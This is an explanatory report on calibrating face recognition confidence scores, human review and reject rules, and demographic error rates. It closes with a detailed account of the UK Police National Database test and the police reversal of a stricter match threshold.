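A right decision at 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the sum, while a wrong one adds 4.6. For the 1,000 decisions above, the log loss is 0.224, and the 24 confident errors contribute almost half of it. The system that always answers 0.936 has a worse log loss, 0.238, even though its ECE is zero. A single error at exactly 100% confidence makes the log loss infinite. In Gorodnichy and Hoshino's test, 16 true matches received a confidence of 0 after rounding, so the log loss of the rounded results would have been infinite.

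Log loss still depends on how many of the test pairs are matches. Forensic scientists therefore often use the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr, which scores the likelihood ratios themselves:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

A system that always gives a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence and has a Cllr of 1. A perfect system has a Cllr of 0, and a badly misleading one can exceed 1. A likelihood ratio of 10,000 receives a penalty of about 0.0001 if the pair shows one person and 13.3 if it shows two. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) describes Cllr as log loss with even odds before the comparison. Same-person and different-person pairs have equal total weight, however many of each the test contains.

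Cllr also helps diagnose what is wrong with a system. *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2022), a protocol for testing speech software, splits it into two parts. The analyst first finds the best possible conversion that keeps the scores in order, as isotonic regression does, and recalculates Cllr. The new value measures how poorly the scores separate the two kinds of pair, and only a better recognition model or better images can reduce it. The difference between the original and new values measures the loss from poor calibration.

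The largest likelihood ratios can be wrong even when all of these averages are good. In *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) show that a calibrated ratio of 10,000 must occur 10,000 times as often among same-person pairs as among different-person pairs. If 1% of same-person pairs get a ratio of about 10,000, only about one in a million different-person pairs should get it, so an analyst would need several million different-person comparisons to check. In a test that large, one different-person pair with a ratio of 10,000 barely changes the Cllr.

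The labelled pairs should resemble the pairs the system will compare in use, just as they should when choosing a threshold. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026), which is about identifying the writers of texts, applies this principle to both the data used to fit the conversion and the data used to check it.

### Confidence as distance from the threshold

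Many people judge confidence by how far a score is from the threshold. They treat a score far above it as a sure match, a score far below it as a sure non-match, and a score close to it as doubtful. In *Stating Comparison Score Uncertainty and Verification Decision Confidence Towards Transparent Face Recognition*, Huber, Terhörst and colleagues (2022) call this distance the "intuitive confidence" and warn that it may work poorly when an owner sets the threshold for a low FMR.

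The invented curves show why. An FMR of one in 1,000 requires a threshold of 0.409, well above the point where the two curves cross. If half of all comparisons are matches, a pair that scores exactly 0.409 has a 95% chance of showing one person, although its distance from the threshold is zero. Pairs at 0.459 and 0.359 are equally far from the threshold, but the decision that the first pair shows one person has a 99.6% chance of being right, while the decision that the second shows two people has only a 39% chance. To keep out impostors, the strict threshold also rejects many pairs that probably match, which distance from the threshold does not reflect.

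Huber and colleagues address this problem by measuring how unsteady each template is. They run an image through the network 100 times, switching off different random parts of the network each time, and record how much each number in the template varies. They use this variation to calculate the uncertainty of the similarity score, and lower the confidence of decisions based on unsteady templates. Two pairs of images with the same score can therefore receive different confidences.

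They tested three recognition models at an FMR of 0.1%, gradually discarding the least confident decisions and measuring how fast the miss rate fell. On Adience, a set of 26,000 photographs that vary widely in quality and age, their measure did slightly better than plain distance. The gain was larger on XQLFW, which includes artificially degraded images. The test shows that the measure ranks doubtful decisions better than plain distance does, but not that decisions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

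Neto, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *PIC-Score*, went after that probability directly. Their method estimates the same-person curve g and the different-person curve f by placing a small bell curve on every labelled score and adding them up. The PIC score is then

PIC = g(s) / (g(s) + f(s))

which is Bayes' rule with even odds beforehand. If the system reports a match, PIC is the confidence. If it reports a non-match, the confidence is 1 − PIC, which can be less than 50%. A strict threshold therefore causes no trouble.

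They compared PIC with other confidence measures on four datasets and five recognition models, at an FMR of 0.1%. These are the results for ArcFace, a widely used model, in percentage points. "Worst bin" is the largest gap in any single bin.

| Dataset | ECE, PIC | ECE, distance | Worst bin, PIC | Worst bin, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adience | 1.48 | 20.89 | 18.00 | 50.46 |
| ColorFeret | 0.96 | 16.99 | 10.91 | 54.82 |
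| LFW | 0.89 | 19.15 | 54.99 | 47.24 |
| Morph | 0.06 | 21.61 | 18.06 | 48.24 |

Across all five models, PIC's ECE ranged from 0.06 to 2.90 points, while that of distance ranged from 17 to 44. Distance isn't a probability, so its large errors are expected. PIC's result on LFW, a set of 13,000 news photographs that are easy for modern models, is more worrying. Its error there averaged under one point but reached 55 points in the worst bin. A reviewer most needs a reliable number in the middle bins, but Neto and colleagues explain that easy datasets leave few pairs there, so the results are unstable.

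PIC can combine several photographs of one person by multiplying their likelihood ratios, so two photographs with ratios of 100 each give 10,000. On Adience, comparing a probe with five stored photographs instead of one cut ArcFace's miss rate from 10.1% to 2.6% and its ECE from 1.48 to 0.11 points. Multiplying assumes that the scores are independent, but a stranger who looks like someone in one photograph will probably look like him in the next. Calibration also did not always improve. For one model on ColorFeret, the ECE rose from 0.96 to 3.03 points with five photographs.

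The even odds need changing for most real uses, as Neto and colleagues acknowledge, citing border control. A PIC score of 0.9999 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 10,000, which gave a 1% probability in the city of a million. They also propose setting the threshold at 1 − FMR, so an owner who wants an FMR of one in 1,000 would accept PIC scores of 0.999 and above. On the invented curves, that threshold gives an FMR of about one in 19,000. If PIC is well calibrated, the rule produces fewer false matches than the owner's target allows, but it would also reject more rightful users than the owner intended.

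### Rescaling the angle

In *Confidence-Calibrated Face and Kinship Verification*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2022) still based confidence on the score's distance from the threshold, but corrected the scale. In their starting formula, confidence rises linearly from 50% at the threshold to 100% at either end of the cosine scale. The passport pair from earlier, with a score of 0.89 and a threshold of 0.60, would get 86%.

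Such confidences are usually too low, because even two good photographs of one person seldom score anywhere near 1. Xu and colleagues' correction, angular scaling calibration, works on the angle between the two templates:

1. Turn the cosine score back into an angle.
2. Multiply the angle by a number w and add a number b.
3. Take the cosine of the result as the new score.
4. Choose w and b so that, over a set of labelled pairs, the new scores lie as close as possible to 1 for the same person and −1 for different people.

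The threshold goes through the same steps as the score, so every match stays a match and only the confidence changes. On LFW, the method brought the average confidence close to the accuracy. The last column gives the results for isotonic regression.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence before | Average confidence after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 99.55% | 70.65% | 98.79% | 28.48 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
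| ResNet50 | 99.23% | 71.68% | 98.33% | 27.84 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| ResNet34 | 98.88% | 73.14% | 97.81% | 25.43 | 1.13 | 1.76 |
| VGG16 | 93.57% | 70.89% | 93.31% | 24.67 | 1.54 | 1.58 |

Before any correction, the most accurate model was the worst calibrated, so calibration can't be judged from accuracy. Isotonic regression, a much older method, calibrated the two most accurate models better than angular scaling did, but angular scaling carried over from one dataset to another. When Xu and colleagues fitted it on IJB-C, a larger set of images and video, and tested it on LFW, the ECE for ResNet101 fell from 28.71 to 1.17 points.

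The results on IJB-C itself are harder to interpret. At an FMR of 0.01%, the method cut the ECE for ResNet101 from 29.64 to 0.47 points. But the dataset has 19,557 matching pairs and 15.6 million non-matching ones, so a program that always answered "different people" with 99.9% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.02 points and never find a match. The reported accuracies also don't fit the stated error rates. At an FMR of 1%, accuracy on this mix of pairs couldn't exceed about 99%, but the reported figure is 99.92%.

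Angular scaling also keeps the defect that Huber and colleagues pointed out. A pair exactly at the threshold always gets 50%, however strict the threshold is. On the invented curves, with the threshold set at an FMR of one in 1,000, the correct probability of a match for that pair would be 95%. The many easy non-matching pairs in IJB-C would hide such an error.

Two very blurred faces can also score high against each other and receive a high confidence. Xu and colleagues lowered the confidence when a network estimated that the images were unreliable. Discarding the least confident decisions then removed errors faster, but the ECE on IJB-C rose from 0.45 points to between 0.98 and 1.72, depending on how much weight they gave to image quality.

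### When the same score means different things

The conversions described so far give all pairs with the same score the same probability, except for the gallery function and the adjustments for unsteady templates or poor images. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition*, argue that this is wrong because a recognition model doesn't work equally well on all faces. Some kinds of face are rare in its training photographs, and the templates of two strangers with that kind of face may lie closer together than those of other strangers. A cosine of 0.5 between two photographs of such faces would then be weaker evidence that they show the same person than it would be for other faces.

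Their simplest version is logistic calibration that takes as input both the score and the midpoint of the two templates, which roughly describes what kind of face the pair shows. Another version adds a correction to ordinary logistic calibration that also depends on how far the midpoint lies from its 20 nearest neighbours in the calibration data. Neither version needs labels for race or sex. Brown and Russell fit logistic calibration, also called Platt scaling, directly to the cosine score, although Xu and colleagues had written that it could not be applied directly to face verification.

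The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Over nine combinations of dataset and model, the simplest version averaged a Brier score of 0.067 for whichever demographic group fared worst. FairCal, an earlier method that sorts faces into 100 clusters and calibrates each separately, averaged 0.073. On LFW, a version with a small neural network scored 0.157, much worse than the simplest version's 0.098 on the same ArcFace templates. The network version had over half a million parameters and at most 6,000 pairs to learn from.

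The effect on recognition was mixed. At a false match rate of 0.1%, the simplest version raised the share of true matches found on LFW from 62.9% to 69.8% with ArcFace, but on BFW, a larger dataset, the share fell from 87.8% to 87.0%. On RFW, a dataset divided into four ethnic groups, FairCal found more matches than any of the new versions with two of the three recognition models.

Part of the gain on LFW may have come from badly prepared images. With one original set of ArcFace templates, plain cosine scores gave an accuracy of 81.68%, and the simplest version of Brown and Russell's calibration method raised it to 84.72%. When they aligned the faces properly and computed new templates with a related ArcFace model, plain cosine scores reached 98.80% and their method 98.78%.

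Their main tests also used separate pairs for calibration and testing, but the same person could appear in both sets. A method that uses the location of templates could do better on people in its calibration data, so its results on new people may be worse. Brown and Russell caution that a correction learned on one set of cameras and people may not carry over to another. They did not test the method on images altered to deceive the system.

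## When a confident error is worse than several doubtful ones

An accuracy figure counts a wrong match at 99% confidence and a wrong match at 60% confidence as one error each. In use, the match at 99% may do far more harm, because people treat it differently. The argument has three steps:

1. An operator reviews results with low stated confidence and acts on the rest.
2. Confident errors therefore skip review, while reviewers get a chance to catch the hedged ones.
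3. So a system that makes fewer errors can cause more harm than a system that makes more, if its errors are confident.

The conclusion depends on how many low-confidence errors the reviewers catch. It also assumes that operators use confidence scores to choose what to review, and some don't.

### Comparing two systems

Suppose an operator reviews every result with a confidence below 0.90, and two systems each make 1,000 decisions:

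| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions at 0.99 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Wrong decisions at 0.99 | 20 | 9 |
| Decisions at 0.60 | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions at 0.60 | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy before review | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| Errors left if reviewers catch 80% | 20 | 17 |
| Errors left if reviewers catch 50% | 20 | 29 |

System B makes more than twice as many errors as System A, but 40 of its 49 errors go to a reviewer. If reviewers catch a share c of those 40, B leaves 9 + 40 × (1 − c) errors. That equals A's 20 when c is 72.5%, so B leaves fewer errors than A only if reviewers catch more than 29 of the 40.

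Much of B's advantage comes from A's overconfidence. B is well calibrated, since 1% of its decisions at 0.99 and 40% of its decisions at 0.60 are wrong. A should have made ten errors at 0.99 but made 20. If A had been well calibrated, reviewers would have had to catch 39 of B's 40 errors at 0.60 for B to do as well as A.

The operator could also review 100 of A's decisions, chosen at random. On average, those would include two errors, and reviewers who catch 80% of errors would remove 1.6. The same effort removes 32 errors from B, because reviewers can use B's confidence scores to choose which decisions to check.

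Reviewers can also introduce errors. Of the 100 results that B sends them, 60 are right. If they catch 80% of the wrong results but also overrule 5% of the right ones, they add three errors, which brings B's total back up to 20 and eliminates its lead.

### Whether confidence decides what gets reviewed

Some products work the way the argument assumes. AWS describes a review service, Amazon Augmented AI, that can send people only the predictions below a confidence threshold. Customers can instead send a random sample, which AWS suggests for regular audits. But according to AWS's *Use Amazon Augmented AI with Amazon Rekognition*, the built-in link to Rekognition covers detecting unsafe images, such as violent ones, and not matching faces. AWS also closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review*. Neto and colleagues propose the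 same arrangement for faces, sending low-confidence decisions to a human operator or a more confident system.

According to POGO, Amazon recommended that police have a person review every match, whatever its score. A police force that follows this advice will review confident errors too, although an officer who sees "99%" may check the match less carefully.

Other operators act on doubtful results. POGO describes a system that Amazon developed with police in Washington County, Oregon, which returned the most likely matches however low their confidence scores. With such a system, a low score makes a wrong match less harmful only if the officer notices the score and takes it seriously.

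The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, typically gave employees no confidence information to help them judge whether a match was false, according to a statement by Commissioner Bedoya. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid kept telling employees to act on alerts without a reasonable basis for believing that any given alert was accurate. CBS News reports that the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in five days, across more than 130 stores. The complaint also describes an employee who stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Where staff act on every alert, all 49 of System B's errors affect members of the public, so System A is the safer choice.

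A search without a threshold names someone even when the right person isn't in the gallery. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) warns that some systems in use may work this way, which leaves the investigator with no sign that the match is false.

Sending low-confidence images to review also works worst on some of the images that need review most. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this on general image classifiers, not face recognition. On noisy images, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. They also altered images to fool the classifiers, then compared clean and altered images in pairs. The altered image had the higher confidence in about 63% of pairs under the weakest attack and 98% under the strongest.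 A confidence threshold would have sent more clean images than altered ones to review.

### When to refer a case

An operator who can't review everything needs a rule for what to review. Chow's rule, which dates from 1970, compares the expected cost of acting with the cost of asking a person. Let p be the probability that a result is wrong, L the cost of acting on a wrong result and R the cost of a review. Acting without review costs p × L on average. A review costs R, if the reviewer always reaches the right answer. The operator should therefore refer the case when p × L is greater than R, or

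p > R / L

Suppose stopping the wrong traveller is as bad as carrying out 200 reviews. R / L is then 1/200, or 0.5%, so the operator should accept a match without review only if it is more than 99.5% likely to be right.

At that ratio, every decision by Systems A and B should be reviewed, because none has a confidence above 0.99. Accepting results at 0.99 makes sense only if a wrong action costs less than 100 reviews. Even then, B may not be worth the extra work. If reviewers catch 80% of its hedged errors and overrule no correct decisions, B leaves three fewer errors than A but needs 100 reviews. It is cheaper only if each error costs more than about 33 reviews. At a gym entrance, where a mistake might lead only to an apology, A could be the better choice.

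Some cases also take more work to review than others, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of the rule that allows for this. Comparing two frames of night-time video could take an hour, while two sharp passport photos take only a moment, so the chance of error must be higher to justify reviewing the video.

The rule applies to non-matches too. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a case where a review is a fifth as bad as an error. In face recognition, that would mean reporting a match when the probability of a match is above 80%, reporting a non-match when it is below 20%, and referring everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision, so an operator needs good calibration mainly around the limits. This is hard to check at 99.5%, because by the rule of three it would take 600 independent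 decisions without an error to show that the error rate is below 0.5%.

False matches and missed matches rarely do equal harm. Suppose a false match does as much harm as 200 extra reviews, and a missed match as much as ten. The operator should then accept a candidate when the probability of a match is above 99.5%, dismiss it when the probability is below 10%, and refer the cases in between for review. In a search for a missing child, a missed match might do as much harm as 1,000 extra reviews, and the operator should dismiss a candidate only when the probability is below 0.1%.

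Real reviewers make mistakes, which changes the rule. If they catch a share c of wrong results and overrule a share o of right ones, and both kinds of mistake cost L, a review is worthwhile when

p × c − (1 − p) × o > R / L

With R / L at 1/200, reviewers who catch 80% of errors and never overrule a right result lower the limit only from 99.5% to 99.4%. If they also overrule 5% of right results, it falls to 93.5%. Above 93.5%, a match is so likely to be right that the reviewers' mistakes and the cost of their time outweigh the errors they catch, so sending more cases to review is not always the cautious choice.

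### How overconfidence defeats the rule

Chow's rule uses the true probability of an error, but an operator has only the system's estimate. Suppose a system gives each of 1,000 matches a confidence of 99.8%, and a wrong action is again as bad as having to do 200 reviews. If that confidence is accurate, two of the matches are wrong, and acting on all of them is as bad as having to do 400 reviews. Checking every match would take 1,000 reviews, so the operator is right to skip review.

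If 20 of the 1,000 matches are wrong instead, acting on every match costs as much as 4,000 reviews. The operator still skips review because the system still reports 99.8% confidence. A well-calibrated system would have reported 98%, and the operator would have reviewed all 1,000 matches at a quarter of the cost.

Underconfidence does less damage in this example. If the system reports 98% confidence when 99.8% of the matches are right, the operator pays for 1,000 reviews to avoid errors that would cost as much as 400. The net loss is the cost of 600 reviews, compared with 3,000 for overconfidence.

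*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, calls the rule inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. Both describe an alternative based on measured error rates, in which the analyst tries different pairs of limits on labelled cases and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. Some versions also cap the share of cases that go to review, which would suit an office with only two reviewers. The method avoids relying on the stated probabilities, but it still requires representative labelled cases.

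### What log loss measures and what it leaves out

Log loss penalizes confident errors heavily. A wrong answer adds 0.9 to the total loss at a confidence of 0.60, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. A developer who trains or selects a system by log loss therefore has a reason not to overstate the system's confidence.

But log loss doesn't measure harm to people. Before review, System A has a log loss of 0.102 and System B has 0.118, so A looks better. Yet B leaves fewer errors when reviewers catch 80% of the doubtful ones. B's log loss includes all 40 of its doubtful errors, even the ones reviewers later catch.

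The penalty also doesn't depend on what people do with the result. A wrong answer at 0.99 confidence adds 4.6 whether it misfiles a family photo or sends police to the wrong house. At a stated confidence of exactly 100% the penalty is infinite, but a wrongful arrest is not infinitely worse at 100% than at 99%. To estimate harm, an operator has to count the errors that remain after review, weight each kind by the harm it does, and add the cost of the reviews.

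### Face recognition that can decline to answer

A system that can decline to decide is said to use abstention, or selective prediction. *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* (2021) lets a system answer "unsure" instead of "same" or "different" when a separate score marks either face as hard to recognise. *ScaleFace* (2022) estimates the uncertainty of each comparison. On IJB-C, at a false match rate of one in 10,000, using this estimate to discard uncertain pairs scored 0.934 for accuracy after rejection, compared with 0.808 for discarding pairs at random.

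Abstention is harder in a search because a search can go wrong in three ways. It can name someone when the person isn't in the gallery, return nobody when the person is, or name the wrong gallery member. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) estimates the risk of each error according to what the system has decided. A high probability that the person isn't in the gallery suggests an error if the system has named someone, but supports the result if it has returned nobody.

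They then remove the riskiest searches bit by bit and measure how fast accuracy improves on the rest, an approach that *Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (2024) also uses. A score of 0 is no better than removing searches at random, and 1 means removing all the errors first. These are the results on IJB-C at three false positive identification rates (FPIR):

| How the searches were ranked | FPIR 5% | FPIR 10% | FPIR 20% |
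|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Distance from the threshold | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Estimated risks, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Estimated risks, tuned weights | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

With equal weights, the many small risks of wrongly returning nobody outweighed the other risks, and the method did worse than plain distance. The tuned weights did best, but Erlygin and colleagues chose them to improve an overall accuracy measure. A police force that considers a false arrest much worse than a lost lead would need different weights. The largest gains came at an FPIR of 20%, which is far too loose for most uses. At 5%, the advantage over distance was slight, and NIST's mugshot figures use 0.3%.

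Missed matches can be confident errors too. When an enrolled person's photo is badly degraded, its template may lie far from every face in the gallery, and the system calculates that the person is almost certainly not enrolled. Erlygin and colleagues added a penalty for rejections based on such vague templates, but the penalty raised the score on IJB-C by at most 0.01.

Pangelinan and colleagues measured how many people a search can miss this way. They ran ten copies of one recognition model, trained from different starting points, and accepted a name only if all ten ranked the same person first. They compared this with a fixed threshold of 0.495, chosen on good mugshots, and with an ideal threshold reset for each condition using the correct answers, which no real operator would have. The table gives the range across nine galleries:

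| | Enrolled people accepted | Absent people wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good mugshots, fixed threshold | 99–100% | 0.1–0.3% |
| Good mugshots, all ten agree | about 100% | 6–8% |
| 14 × 14 pixels, fixed threshold | 0.6–1.7% | about 0% |
| 14 × 14 pixels, ideal threshold | 63–72% | 28–38% |
| 14 × 14 pixels, all ten agree | 28–46% | 2–3% |

On the tiny images, the fixed threshold produced almost no false matches but missed at least 98% of the enrolled people. An operator who counted only false matches would think it was working perfectly. Agreement among the ten copies recovered some of the missed people, and at least 97% of the enrolled people accepted this way got the right name, compared with 66% to 84% under the ideal threshold. But on good mugshots, all ten copies agreed on a wrong name in at least one in 18 searches for people who weren't in the gallery, and an investigator who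 took unanimity as proof would confidently misidentify the person in those searches.

The copies shared their design and training photographs, so they may also mistake the same people for each other. The test used artificially degraded mugshots of Black men and galleries of at most about 13,000 people. Pangelinan and colleagues leave open whether agreement would hold up in a much larger gallery.

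A missed match in a police search is also unlikely to reach a reviewer, because the search returns no candidate to check. A traveller wrongly rejected at a gate can complain to staff, but an investigator whose search finds no match has no reason to suspect an error. To find these errors, the operator has to review a sample of the searches that found no match as well as the doubtful matches.

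## Checking scores across groups of people and image conditions

A threshold chosen from everyone's scores together gives only an overall error rate. That rate can be accurate even when the rate for young Black women, or for pictures taken at night, is many times higher. Calibrated probabilities have the same weakness, because they can be correct on average while being too high or too low for every group.

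### One threshold, several error rates

In the invented curves used so far, comparisons of different people score around 0.10. Suppose this describes group A, and that a recognition model is worse at telling members of group B apart, perhaps because its developers trained it on few faces like theirs. Two strangers from group B score 0.20 on average. Same-person scores centre on 0.60 in both groups, and every curve has a standard deviation of 0.10.

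| Threshold | False match rate, group A | False match rate, group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 44 | 17 |
| 0.50 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 740 | 43 |
| 0.60 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 32,000 | 110 |

Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer in both groups but widens the ratio between them, because a bell curve falls proportionally faster farther from its center. To give group B the false match rate that group A has at 0.50, the owner would need to set group B's threshold at 0.60. That would reject half of group B's true matches, instead of 16%.

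The same shift also causes errors when scores are converted to probabilities. A score of 0.50 has a likelihood ratio of about 1,800 in group A and 55 in group B. If one comparison in 100 is a match in each group, the probability of a match at that score is 95% in group A and 36% in group B. An analyst who fits one curve to equal numbers of pairs from both groups would get 52%. This is the correct match rate for all pairs with that score, so checking the pooled pairs would not reveal that it is 43 percentage points too low for group A and 16 points too high for group B.

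When results are pooled across groups, poor calibration is easiest to miss in a small group. Suppose a system reports 1,000 matches at 90% confidence, and 900 of them are right. If 900 of the matches come from the larger group and 819 of those are right, that group's accuracy is 91%. The smaller group then has 81 right out of 100, nine points below the stated confidence. An analyst can see this gap only by calculating the calibration error for each group separately.

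### The test of the Police National Database

British police compare faces from CCTV, phones and doorbells with about 19 million custody photographs (taken when people were detained) in the Police National Database (PND). Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month using software from Cognitec, according to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The Home Office paid for an independent test of that software, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published in December.

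The laboratory reused photographs of 401 volunteers from its 2022 evaluation of the NeoFace software. It built a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the gallery and 3,914 for volunteers who weren't. The probes included formal portraits, pictures taken on a phone or an ordinary camera, and selfies. Most were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes.

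Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, and the result was almost identical in every group. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have concluded that the software treated everyone alike. The differences appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold and counted searches for absent people:

| Group | FPIR at 0.70 | FPIR at 0.75 | FPIR at 0.80 | FPIR at 0.85 | Enrolled people found at 0.80 | Enrolled people found at 0.90 |
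|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 99.0% | 91.9% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 99.4% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 99.2% | 86.9% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 90.5% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
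| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 98.9% | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, nearly one in ten searches for a Black woman who was not enrolled returned someone else, compared with one in 250 for a Black man. The overall rate of 2.7% does not show this difference. At 0.90 there were no false positives, but the software failed to find 13% of enrolled Black volunteers, 9% of white volunteers and 2% of Asian volunteers.

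A new threshold would also help some groups more than others. Scores ran higher for Asian volunteers than for white volunteers, with more strangers reaching 0.80 and more true matches reaching 0.90. A stricter threshold would protect Asian volunteers from false matches while losing few true ones. For Black men, the scores of strangers and true matches were closer together than for white men. The lowest threshold in the table with no false positives is 0.85 for Black men and 0.80 for white men. At those settings, the software found 95.3% of enrolled Black men and 98.8% of enrolled white men, so giving each group its own threshold would not have closed the gap.

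Black women had about five times the FPIR of white women at a threshold of 0.70, 12 times at 0.75 and around 100 times at 0.80. The ratio also grows with the threshold in the invented curves. The ratio at 0.80 made headlines but is the least certain of the three. The laboratory reports a rate of 0.04% for white women, with a standard error of 0.04 points, as would be expected if one person caused all the false positives. One more such woman would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap itself is not in doubt, because the rate for Black women has a standard error of only 2.6 points.

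Younger people also had more false positives. At 0.80, the rate was 5.2% for volunteers aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* lists older people among those with higher error rates, but the laboratory found the opposite for false positives.

At a setting of 0.85, the laboratory judged the differences in FPIR not statistically significant. One of its criteria counts a system as equitable if the differences are not significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, and 1.2% of the searches for them still returned a stranger at 0.85.

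### What the percentages mean for the real database

The PND holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery, so its false positive rates at the same thresholds must be higher. By the rule of three, zero false positives in 3,914 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.08%. If the comparisons were independent, a gallery 100 times larger could raise that to about 8%. The test therefore can't show that a threshold of 0.90 would produce no false positives on the PND.

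The gap between groups could also be different in the full database. If the custody photographs follow the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, about 1% show Black women. That would be some 190,000 pictures, six times as many as in the test. Nearly 16 million would show white people, 260 times as many as in the test. A search for a white suspect would then cover far more potential lookalikes than the searches for white volunteers did, so the ratio could be much smaller than 100. Nobody has published a test on the full database that would settle this.

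In this kind of search, a false positive harms someone in the gallery, whose face turns up in an investigation of a stranger's crime. The laboratory worked out who would be harmed if the mix of people in the probe images matched the arrest figures. The last two columns show whose face ranked first in searches for people who were not in the gallery.

| Group | Share of probes | Share of false top candidates, no threshold | Share of false top candidates, threshold 0.70 |
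|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 47% | 29% |
| Asian men | 7% | 19% | 27% |
| Black men | 9% | 10% | 16% |
| Black women | 1% | 4% | 9% |

The threshold more than doubled Black women's share of the first-ranked candidates in searches for absent people, but it also left 87% of these searches with no candidate. Out of 1,000 such searches, the number that put a Black woman first would fall from about 40 to about 12, and the number that put a white man first would fall from 470 to about 38. Whether the threshold made the searches fairer depends on whether one compares the groups with each other or counts the innocent people from each group who appear.

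### How police raised the threshold and then lowered it

According to *Police*, a parliamentary answer by the policing minister (Jones, 2026), the laboratory gave the Home Office its draft findings in March 2024, and ministers learned of the bias that October. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the country's police forces, ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order within weeks. Wilding and Boffey obtained the NPCC documents that explain the reversal, and report on them in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The higher threshold greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained about getting fewer leads.

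Accounts of the dates differ. Wilding and Boffey write that police chiefs heard of the bias in September 2024 and that the reversal came a month after the increase. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*, which summarises a later inspection, dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024.

The fall from 56% to 14% does not show how many true matches the police lost, because a "potential match" may be a stranger. In the laboratory's test, even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only eight true matches in every 100. If the two police settings lay within that range, lost true matches on good photographs can't explain a drop of three quarters. Many of the missing leads may have been strangers, in which case the forces lost little of value. Or police images may be so much worse than the test photographs that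 true matches often score below the stricter threshold, which would justify the complaint.

Police could have found out by taking solved cases in which other evidence had established who was in the picture, rerunning the images at both settings, and counting how often the right person appeared. Their existing records are a poor substitute because, according to Biometric Update, inspectors found that forces often lacked the information to judge what these searches contribute to investigations.

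The NPCC and the Home Office refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold is in use, but the Home Office says that at this threshold the software found an enrolled person in more than 99% of the test searches. Based on the laboratory's figures, that rate suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positives were common among Asian volunteers and Black women.

### The official replies and the replacement

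The Home Office mainly replies that a trained user and an investigating officer check every potential match, and that police must treat a match as intelligence and look for other evidence before acting. According to DESIblitz, the NPCC's lead for the database said the return to the old threshold was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm, and that reissued training guards against the bias. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept the bias.

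Human checks can remove a wrong candidate, but only after the software has selected which faces officers see. Wilding and Boffey write that, by November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND searches. That is weak reassurance, since police inspectors later said they could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), so it could not have pressed the point earlier.

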